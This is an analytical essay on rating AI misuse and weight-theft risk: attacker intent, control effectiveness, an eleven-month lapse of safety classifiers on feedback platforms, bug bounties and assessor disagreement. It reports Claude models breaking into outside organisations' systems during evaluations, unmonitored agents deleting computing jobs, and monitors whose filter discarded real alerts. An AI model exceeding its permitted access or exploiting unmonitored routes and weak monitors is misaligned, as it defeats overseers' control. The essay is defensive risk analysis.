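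Attackers can also react to the assessment itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too hard. The attacker carries out the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, so that even a random ranking would prove correct. Publishing a list of routes to misuse, as Anthropic does, could have either effect, but only on attackers who trust the developer's judgement more than their own.

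Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000.

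The best defence depends on what the attacker will be able to learn, which the defender may not know. Plan B looks like the attacker's better bet. If the attacker can't find out whether B would work, protecting against B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both plans. If the attacker can find out, and will turn to A if B wouldn't work, protecting against both is better, saving an expected 576,000 lives compared with 540,000 for protecting against B alone.

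The same example shows why a low chance of an attempt can be misleading. An attacker who could investigate both plans would attack only if at least one would work, and the chance of that is 72%. Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk to the defender, because an attack is certain in the other cases. But every attack by this attacker would succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who can't investigate either plan.

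Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a faulty machine. This argument has some merit, because an assessor who knew that the attacker would investigate B could assign a 60% chance to B and 40% to A, adjust the chances of success to match, and get the right answer from the formula. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible, but they object to assigning a probability to an attacker's choice without working out how the attacker will choose.

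### What the National Research Council recommended

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. Its model divided an attack into 17 stages, and experts supplied a probability for each choice the terrorists might make. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed this work in 2008. The review's chapter on the model, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, objects that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The estimated chance that terrorists would choose an agent would therefore not change if scientists discovered that it was far deadlier than they had thought.

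The committee wanted the analysis to produce these probabilities instead of taking them as inputs. An assessor would describe what the terrorists want and what they can see of the defences, then work out their best option. The committee also recommended removing the stages for how often terrorists would attack and whether they would attack again. DHS had made a mathematical error in the latter. If terrorists had a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, they could expect to make ten before the authorities stopped them, but the formula gave 1.25 and a revised version gave 91. Even a correct formula would have assumed that nothing changed between attacks, whereas the committee expected any detected attack to change all the probabilities.

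The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several alternatives. In one, the defender invests in protection, the attacker observes this and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. Cox recommends a similar method with only the first two steps. The table applies those two steps to an invented developer with a fixed security budget.

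| Where the developer spends | Hacking succeeds | Bribing an employee succeeds | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Server security | 4% | 15% | 15% |
| Half on each | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose an assessor estimates an 80% chance that the attacker will try hacking and a 20% chance that it will try bribery, whatever the developer does. Spending the whole budget on server security then looks better than splitting it between the two threats, because the attacker's average chance of success is 6.2% instead of 9.2%. But an attacker who noticed the stronger servers would turn to bribery and have a 15% chance. Splitting the budget limits the attacker's chance to 10% whichever method it chooses, but if the attacker has no way to bribe anyone, its chance is 9% instead of 4%.

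The committee accepted that drawback and considered it good management to prepare for the worst attack. It cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group wanted to cause as much damage as possible, but noted that other terrorists might have different priorities. An assessor using this method still has to judge intent, but only in the sense of what the attacker wants (money, for most criminal groups), which is often easier to judge than whether it will attack.

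The committee also recommended red teaming as a fairly cheap way to find what the defenders have overlooked, although it doesn't show them how to divide their spending.

A second committee examined DHS's work more broadly in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It approved of threat, vulnerability and consequence as headings for organising information, but concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Multiplication works for natural hazards because the chance of a storm doesn't depend on how vulnerable the buildings are, whereas terrorists can choose a target because it is vulnerable. The committee told DHS to write risk = f(T,V,C) instead, meaning that risk depends in some way on the three factors. This avoids the false assumption that the factors are independent, but analysts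 can't use it to produce a rating until they have worked out how the factors combine.

The committee also criticised DHS for giving little weight to threat because it was uncertain, and more to consequences because they were easier to estimate. It wanted analysts to state the uncertainty instead. AI developers face the same temptation to give threat little weight when they rely on capability thresholds.

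The National Research Council found DHS's response to the 2008 review incremental and thought much deeper changes were needed. But it also considered qualitative comparisons useful for decisions about very different risks, so its criticism of fixed probabilities isn't an argument for replacing words with numbers. The criticism applies equally when an assessor rates a threat actor "unlikely" to attack regardless of the defences.

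### Four ways of handling intent

An assessor can assume that the threat actor wants to attack and rate only its capability. RAND's security levels work this way, and its feasibility scores count willingness only for an attacker that already wants the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI also assume intent when they set capability thresholds for models. This assumption does little harm when rating theft, because the same defences may be necessary whether one state wants the weights or five do. It does more harm when rating misuse, because a developer that treats every biology question as a possible attack will block many researchers to stop a few criminals. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers for this reason.

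Another way is to rate the risk assuming that someone tries. RAND's scores are based on this assumption, and so is Anthropic's description of stealing its weights as "very challenging" for most attackers. NIST also allows an organisation with little evidence to assume that an attack is certain. The drawback is that such a rating doesn't give a yearly risk. The assumption also needs to specify the attacker because, as Brown and Cox point out, a patient attacker who waits for a good opportunity will succeed more often than an impatient one, but will attack less often.

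Assessors can also infer intent from past behaviour. NIST's template records whether an organisation or its peers have seen an attack before, and Anthropic studies the operations it disrupts. But a group may have avoided an attack only because it was too difficult. If a model makes the attack easier, the group's past behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do next.

The fourth way is to model the opponent's choices, as both committees advised. None of the three organisations does this fully. NIST warns that attackers respond to defences, but its tables include no calculation of how. Anthropic lists eight routes to a known weapon but judges each separately, and doesn't work out which one a threat actor would choose if the developer closed the easiest. Its August estimate of how likely a well-resourced threat actor is to attempt a new kind of weapon is an input to its analysis. The 2008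 committee wanted estimates of this kind to be a result of the analysis.

For most AI risks, it is more useful to rate the risk assuming an attempt, and to give a separate range for how often attempts are likely, than to rate intent directly as NIST does. A reader who disagrees about intent could then change the range and keep the rating.

### Intent in known cases of misuse

The best-known chemical and biological attacks had different motives. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella to keep voters at home during a local election. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. In 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory,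 who died before prosecutors could charge him.

These cases show that some people are willing to use such weapons, but only Aum is known to have wanted deaths on a large scale. An assessor who counted all three as evidence of intent to cause a pandemic would be exaggerating. The anthrax case also suggests that an assessor can easily suspect the wrong people, since a list of likely attackers in 2001 would probably have started with foreign terrorists.

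Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an espionage operation that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and focused particularly on military drones. The choice of victims is good evidence of what the group wanted, but an assessor who inferred its aims only from the Ukrainian targets would not have predicted that it would also steal more than 300,000 identity records from a North African technology authority.

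Other attackers had no particular victim in mind. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters searched for exposed passwords and access keys, broke in wherever they could, and demanded money. One of them collected 1.8 million Android apps to search. On NIST's scale their targeting would be Low, although they stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. At an energy company, the attackers claimed they could control the charging current of electric cars at customers' homes. If that was true, they could have caused physical harm, but the claim isn't evidence that they wanted to, since such a threat also helps an extortionist get paid.

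Investigators could once infer something about an attacker's motive from their skill, because only a state or a large criminal group could run a sophisticated campaign. Anthropic thinks this no longer works. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator all ran multi-victim campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

The Russian operation also shows that attackers can now respond quickly to a defence. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, then altered the software until the products no longer detected it. If an assessor had rated the attack unlikely to succeed because the defender could recognise the software, that rating might soon have been wrong.

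Anthropic defines uplift in these cases as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. As an example of speed, one attacker went from a stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. As an example of scale, another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Depth seems to mean how far an attacker can get into unfamiliar systems or specialist knowledge. The Russian group, for example, spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was built.

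These descriptions suggest that ratings of intent can become outdated. A criminal who wouldn't spend six months on an attack might be willing to spend an afternoon on it, without wanting the money any more than before. The descriptions don't measure uplift, since they include no comparison without AI.

### Intent to steal weights

There is much less evidence about theft of model weights. By 2024, RAND had counted one or two leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral. These appear to have come from people with legitimate access, and none is a confirmed theft by a hacker or a spy.

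Other public cases concern secrets about AI rather than weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal message forum in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

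Anthropic's September cases provide some indirect evidence of intent. The Russian group stole a drone maker's proprietary software, so at least one group with apparent state links will steal valuable AI-related technology when it suits its aims. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole companies' keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks. The only case involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. People clearly want access to these models and copies of their abilities. But stealing keys and distilling a model are easier than stealing its weights, so even a threat actor with a strong motive might never attempt it.

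### Why the attackers who get caught are a poor sample

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found, not typical misuse. Cases are also included only if the attacker chose Claude over another company's model or one that anyone can download, and Anthropic then noticed. Goldstein and Sastry warn that such selection effects are unavoidable when people try to hide their behaviour.

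Careless attackers are probably easier to notice. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server and several of the tokens that controlled the operation. Suppose 100 careless fraudsters and 20 careful spies misuse a model, and the developer detects half of the fraudsters but only one spy in twenty. It will find 50 fraudsters and one spy, so spies will make up about 17% of the attackers but only 2% of the detected cases. The developer can't correct for this without knowing its detection rate for each group.

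Even a complete record could mislead an assessor, because attackers choose their methods. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical example in which elite and ordinary attackers use two types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A succeeds | Type B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

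Type B succeeds more often than type A for both groups of attackers. Type A has the higher success rate in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it, so a defender who sees only that row will conclude that type A is the greater danger. If the defender blocked type A and everyone switched to type B, with each group's type B success rate unchanged, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

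The elite success rate for type B comes from only eleven attacks, and those attackers may have picked unusually easy targets, so the real increase could be much smaller. Even so, the defender couldn't predict the increase from the totals. For AI misuse, a developer would need to know who was behind each case and why they chose that method. Anthropic found that skill no longer identifies an attacker, which makes this harder.

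## Whether control effectiveness can be judged in advance

An assessor can inspect a developer's controls but can't see an attacker's plans, so control effectiveness should be easier to rate than intent. Control effectiveness is how far a control reduces likelihood or impact against a stated threat actor. But a single rating such as "effective" has to combine several judgments: whether the control runs everywhere the assessor assumes, whether it stops this threat actor, whether it keeps working, and whether the other controls would fail along with it.

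Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests but runs on only 98% of a developer's traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across the traffic, it blocks about 97% of them, so three times as many get through as the tests suggest. A threat actor who finds the other 2% faces no classifier. Improving the classifier to block 99.9% wouldn't help against that actor, but extending it to the remaining traffic would.

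### The evidence developers offer

Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outside hackers for jailbreaks, mainly tests whether the classifiers stop skilled people. Approved hackers try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated grader checks how informative the answers are. Anthropic generally runs a separate bounty before significantly changing the classifiers.

A hacker who succeeds in Anthropic's bug bounty proves that the classifiers have a weakness. If nobody succeeds, the classifiers may be strong, but the test's eight questions can't represent a project lasting months. Participants also sign a confidentiality agreement and work where Anthropic can monitor them, so people planning a crime are unlikely to join. Anthropic acknowledges that the bounty would work less well if jailbreaks were worth more than it pays, and it looks for signs that people are selling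 them.

Outside testers may find jailbreaks that the bounty misses. thezvi concluded from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubted that even AISI was close to the limit of what a tester could find. So if a weaker team finds no jailbreak, that is poor evidence that none exists.

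Two teams searching separately for weaknesses can give a rough estimate of how many remain, by a method that biologists use to count fish. If one team finds 12 jailbreaks, another finds 10, and 6 of these were found by both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20, of which 4 are still unknown. If both teams had found only 2 of the same jailbreaks, the estimate would be 60, with 40 unknown. Both teams probably find the easy ones first, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

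Monitoring for public jailbreaks shows only whether a person with no special contacts could find one. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as publicly known if an ordinary internet search readily turns it up. It had also planned to run slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations, which could have shown how often people used jailbreaks. By February it had given this work less priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. That may have been a sensible use of staff, but it removed a way to measure how well the controls worked in use.

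The speed of repair determines how long a known weakness matters. Suppose a new universal jailbreak becomes public every 60 days. If Anthropic takes 6 days to fix each one, a jailbreak is available one day in ten, and if it takes 12 days, one day in five. Those are the two ends of the range in Anthropic's forecast, so doubling the repair time would be enough to move from the low end to the high end. In February, Anthropic was still fixing the most recent jailbreak, and its repairs were already slower than it had hoped. Repair times also cover only reported jailbreaks.

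### Eleven months without classifiers

All of this evidence concerned classifiers that were running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. This affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's description of the August report. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations.

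Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even the kind of threat actor described in CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. It also thought a threat actor could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance in a red-teaming role.

Anthropic had checks meant to catch inconsistent protection. It regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that all three blocked the same content. It also took a periodic inventory of where its models ran. But the February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a place where misuse could happen, and the tests could not find gaps on platforms that nobody had listed.

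Anthropic said in a footnote to its February report that if the output classifiers went down and models answered harmful questions, it would treat this as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare. On the feedback platforms, the classifiers were off every day for eleven months. Only contractors and staff could have benefited, whereas anyone can use a public jailbreak, but for any threat actor among those contractors and staff, the February assessment was wrong throughout.

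After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number | Staff reading that The Next Web describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

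Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, provided that Sonnet 5 flagged most of the dangerous conversations. It is weaker evidence about red-teamers. Even if none of the 30 transcripts involved misuse, as many as roughly 35 of the 378 could have, at 95% confidence. A malicious red-teamer would also be hard to recognise, because red-teamers were supposed to ask dangerous questions. The point about short conversations depends on Anthropic's assumption that a non-expert needs weeks of help, which thezvi disputes.

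Anthropic raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" without finding that anyone had been harmed. This is reasonable, because a rating describes what could have happened, and there can be a risk even when no harm follows. Anthropic also thought the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi agreed with this concern. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where none were running.

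### Design and operation

Financial auditors distinguish between a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would achieve its purpose if people operated it as intended, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked that way over a period. For example, a company may require two managers to approve every payment above $10,000. An auditor first considers whether the rule would prevent fraud, then picks payments from throughout the year and checks that each has two approvals. If all 25 payments in a random sample pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence.

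Bug bounties and red-teaming before release mostly test the design of controls. The gap on the feedback platforms was a failure of operation, so even an excellent bounty result would not have revealed it. Before release, an assessor can test the design of a model's controls, but can only use the record of similar controls to predict how they will operate.

An auditor could have found the gap by asking for proof that the classifier had checked particular exchanges, but success would have depended heavily on how those exchanges were chosen. If contractors produced 1% of all traffic, a random sample of 25 exchanges would have only a 22% chance of including one of theirs, and the auditor would need about 300 for a 95% chance. One exchange from each platform would have been enough if the auditor had a complete list of platforms.

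SOC 2, a common type of audit for technology companies, makes the same distinction. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months. Anthropic says it has tried to align its weight security broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and two ISO standards. This is a weaker claim than saying an auditor tested every control on the weights. In a SOC 2 audit, management describes the system to be audited, so an auditor who doesn't question the description may miss whatever management has forgotten.

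Safety engineers face a similar problem with equipment that is rarely used. A shut-off valve in a chemical plant can jam unnoticed until an emergency. Suppose such a valve jams once every ten years on average. If engineers test it once a year, a fault lasts about six months before they find it, so the valve is out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests cut this to about 0.4%. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that someone can turn off without any visible problem. Weekly test prompts on the feedback platforms would probably have cut the gap from eleven months to a few days.

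Assessors would give readers more useful information if they rated a control's design and operation separately. A developer could then report that its classifier stops most novices in tests, and that last week it confirmed the classifier was running on nine of its ten platforms.

### Controls that fail together

Developers use several controls so that one can stop what another misses. If two controls each miss 10% of attempts and their failures are independent, only 1% of attempts get past both. If instead a shared weakness lets 1% of attempts past both controls, and each control independently misses a further 9%, about 1.8% get through. If the shared weakness explained every failure, 10% would get through, and the second control would add nothing.

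On the feedback platforms, one setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The Next Web notes that nobody could find that traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. An assessor who had counted blocking and monitoring as two independent layers would have been wrong about both. The models' training presumably still led them to refuse some requests, but Anthropic had written in February that widely known jailbreaks get around such refusals in most AI models.

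Anthropic found that many reported jailbreaks relied on overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the weakness behind one jailbreak may also block others that nobody has discovered.

Controls can also depend on each other in sequence, so that the weakest one limits the whole system. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of AI agents for signs that a model is misbehaving, which is a different danger from misuse but raises the same measurement problem. In February, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. A second model discarded false alarms before people reviewed the rest, but Anthropic had not tested that model in the same way. thezvi reports that by August the second stage was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. If the monitor catches 91% of attacks and the filter keeps 40% of those, people see only about 36%, so a rating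 based on the 91% would greatly overstate the system's effectiveness.

### Protection against "most attackers"

The claim about weight theft is hard to judge for a different reason, because it depends on which attackers Anthropic counts. The company aims to make its strongest models highly protected against "most attackers". Its February report excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders.

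Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with no espionage skills could therefore qualify.

A claim about most attackers can be true and still leave out most of the risk. Suppose a thousand groups want to steal the weights. The claim covers 970 of them, each with a 0.01% chance of succeeding this year, and excludes 30, each with a 1% chance. The developer is well protected against 97% of attackers, but the other 3% account for about three-quarters of the expected thefts. A rating should name the attackers it covers, for example by using RAND's classes, because readers can't tell from the word "most" how much of the danger remains.

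People have also disputed whether Anthropic met its own ASL-3 standard for these models. Cloud companies run Anthropic's models on their own machines, and one critic argued that senior managers at those companies have the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. The critic thought this might apply to hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens. The critic also thought that readers of the policy would not have guessed that it excluded these managers as sophisticated insiders.

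An Anthropic employee replied that the standard covers partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but called this a personal impression and had not followed all the details of how the company checked its partners' controls. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone the standard excludes as a security incident. The critic doubted that the protection extended as far as the employee believed.

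The two sides therefore disagreed partly about what the standard meant and partly about a fact. Publishing the definition of an insider helps clarify the standard. Settling the factual question requires a test at a partner's data centre, and neither side offered a result from one. Such disputes may now be harder to settle, because Anthropic has kept the broad goals of its policy but dropped the specific lists of required controls in earlier versions, which it found too rigid.

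Anthropic lists ten notable security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave, approval by a second employee, and software that blocks unapproved programs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by a security practitioner, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Publishing the caveats might help a thief, but without them outsiders can't tell which controls have exceptions.

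Controls against theft may also become less effective even if no one weakens them. Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as it adds computing providers whose security varies. It also expects better misuse controls to make theft more attractive, since a thief with a private copy can avoid them. An assessor who credits a new classifier with reducing misuse should therefore check whether the rating for theft still holds.

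### Why no detected theft is weak evidence

If a developer has never detected a theft of its weights, how reassuring that is depends on how likely it would have been to notice one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has already stolen the weights. If the developer would detect 30% of thefts, the lack of any detection lowers the assessor's estimate only to about 7%. If it would detect 90%, the estimate falls to about 1%.

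Other incidents at Anthropic suggest caution about assuming a high detection rate. In April 2026, the company learned from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, that contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. In another case, described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, staff discovered unmonitored AI agents only because one of them had deleted a large number of computing jobs.

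Claude models also broke into the systems of three outside organisations during security evaluations. Anthropic found these break-ins by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, and thezvi points out that it began the review only after similar problems at OpenAI. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office (2026) lists questions the company had not fully answered, including whether it can now confirm that there were no other incidents.

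These incidents happened outside the systems that protect the weights, and Anthropic may watch those systems more closely. The incidents are also a selection of cases in which detection went badly, because problems that monitoring catches at once rarely become news. But theft of the weights could be harder to discover than any of these incidents, because copying the weights would delete nothing and might never prompt a tip.

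A developer can measure how often it detects theft attempts by hiring testers to try to copy a harmless file as large as the weights out of the protected systems, without warning the staff who watch for intruders. If the staff caught 18 of 20 attempts, having detected no real thefts would be much stronger evidence that none had occurred, at least by thieves no more skilled than the testers.

### What independent testing adds

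Independent testers may have skills that a developer lacks, and they have less reason to want a good result. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi at first thought this was fine, then changed his mind. The result suggests that the company's own search was good, but it also means that the monitoring had worse weaknesses than the ones the tester found.

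Reviewers can also check whether the evidence supports the rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied unpublished material, found the case for that section's "very low" rating inadequate. Nobody outside Anthropic published a comparable review of the weapons section, where the missing classifiers mattered.

Such a review might not have found the gap. Testers with an ordinary customer account will learn how well the classifiers work for customers, and reviewers who read only the company's description of its controls will miss whatever the company missed. To find a forgotten platform, reviewers would need access to the company's systems and permission to list every route to a model themselves. Outside reviewers usually lack this kind of access, but Anthropic gave it to one of its own models, Mythos 5, which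 lacks their independence. Mythos 5 searched internal messages, documents and code, and Anthropic published its criticisms of the August report, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".

Testing can also create gaps, because some testers need a model with certain safeguards turned off. The break-ins during evaluations happened in third-party environments. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. An assessor listing where controls might be missing should therefore include the testers' own systems.

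## Whether assessors agree, and whether they are right

A developer and an outside reviewer can examine the same controls and rate them differently. Assessors agree when they give the same rating on the same evidence, and they are accurate when that rating matches what happens. If one assessor rates a theft Low and another rates it High on the same scale, at least one is wrong. If both rate it Low, they may still share a mistake, such as not knowing about a platform where no classifiers were running.

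Agreement is much easier to test than accuracy. Researchers can test agreement by giving several people the same case and comparing their ratings, but to test accuracy they also need events to compare the ratings with.

### Security professionals scoring the same flaws

The best evidence on agreement comes from a related practice, scoring the severity of software flaws. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which a person answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which corresponds to a level such as Medium (4.0 to 6.9) or High (7.0 to 8.9). The procedure resembles NIST's in that people judge the factors and a fixed rule combines their judgments.

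In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work, with 6.5 years' experience of it on average, to score four flaws from short written descriptions. The researchers concentrated on three of the eight questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares in the column before it.

| Question | Flaw | Share giving the more common answer | Chance that two people agree |
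|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over a network? | Harmful file opened in Google Chrome | About 70% | 58% |
| Does the attack come over a network? | Harmful file opened in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% | 52% |
| Does the victim have to do something? | Harmful link | 76% | 64% |
| Does the victim have to do something? | Harmful code stored on a web page | 58% | 51% |
| Does the damage spread beyond the faulty component? | Each of five flaws | About 60% | 52% |

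On some of these questions, the professionals agreed barely more than 50% of the time, which is how often two people would agree if they chose between two options by tossing coins. One participant said that asking ten people about the last question would get "10 coin tosses".

Participants also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, along with two new ones. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) were at a different severity level. Of these, 24 were lower and 27 higher, so the participants had not become stricter or more lenient as a group. 68% of them changed the level of at least one of their two ratings.

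Years of using CVSS had no measurable effect on how often people gave the officially correct answer, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues found that experience improved accuracy. People who consulted the official guidance while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. Personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation, so Wunder and colleagues mostly blame unclear questions and guidance scattered across three documents.

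An answer is "correct" here if it matches the guidance, whether or not the flaw later caused the damage its score implied. Even a perfect result would have shown only that people apply the rules the same way.

One participant wanted a Low score for a minor weakness and got it by arbitrarily answering that an attacker would need physical access. A fixed formula therefore doesn't stop an assessor from choosing the score first, because someone who knows the formula can pick inputs that produce it.

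The percentages don't transfer to ratings of AI misuse or weight theft. The study probably makes disagreement look worse than it is in practice, because the researchers chose questions that experts had called troublesome and the participants worked alone from brief descriptions. At work, 55% of them always or often have a colleague review their scores. On the other hand, rating a criminal group's intent is harder than scoring a software flaw. A flaw is a fixed object that people can examine, and CVSS does not require anyone to judge an attacker's motives or the probability of an attack.

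The reason for the disagreement does transfer. Experienced people disagree when a definition can be read in two ways, and NIST's levels rely on phrases that can be, such as "somewhat likely" and "moderate expertise". If two assessors agree 60% of the time on each of three NIST inputs (the chance that an attack starts, the chance that it succeeds and the impact), and these agreements are independent, they will agree on all three only 22% of the time. Their final ratings will match more often, because NIST's tables give many combinations of inputs the same rating, but assessors whose ratings match may still have disagreed on the inputs.

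### What readers take from a probability word

Assessors can also agree on a probability and still fail to communicate it. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

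The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes definitions for the probability words in its reports. "Very unlikely", for example, means a chance of less than 10%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries and found that people generally took such words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the reports' writers intended. Interpretations were closer to the definitions when the sentence also included the numerical range.

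These were lay readers of climate reports, so the size of the effect may differ for a board member reading about weight theft. But the direction matters for AI risk because most of the probabilities are small, and a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean something closer to 50% will think the danger is greater than the assessor meant. If the developer has published no definition of its term, as with Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", nobody can tell which readers have misunderstood it.

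Intelligence agencies try to make words such as "unlikely" clearer by assigning each a fixed range of probabilities. A 2015 US directive divides the scale into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). British analysts use a different yardstick, which the NCSC applies to cyber threats. Each system makes its own reports clearer, but the same word can still mean different things in the two systems. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45% in the American system and roughly 25 to 35% in the British one, so a 40% chance is "unlikely" to American analysts and a "realistic possibility" to British ones.

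Bands also help only if analysts use them. The US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a scale of probability words, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgements used none of them and were instead made with "high confidence" or "moderate confidence". Strictly, confidence describes how good the basis for an estimate is. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Readers and analysts often treat confidence and probability as the same, and a verdict such as "low, but with substantial uncertainty" is open to the same confusion unless the assessor explains which part is the probability.

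A developer that wanted to adopt probability bands would need to design its own, because the existing ones are too coarse at low probabilities. The American system describes both a 1% and a 4% annual chance of catastrophe as "almost no chance", and it has no band for anything below 1%, where most estimates for AI-enabled weapons fall. The developer could solve most of this problem by using several bands below 5%, each covering perhaps a fivefold or tenfold range, and printing the figures next to the word every time.

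### Agreement about AI risks

No published study appears to have had several assessors separately rate the same case of AI misuse or weight theft and then compared their ratings. This is surprising, since such a test would be inexpensive and several developers now publish ratings that other people rely on.

Righetti had six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) review his estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. They gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. This is weak evidence that assessors agree, because people who review someone else's number tend to stay near it, and similar medians can hide large differences between individuals.

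In a larger survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, defined as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Two respondents at opposite ends of that range would be unlikely to reach the same conclusions in a risk report. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so it isn't purely about misuse.

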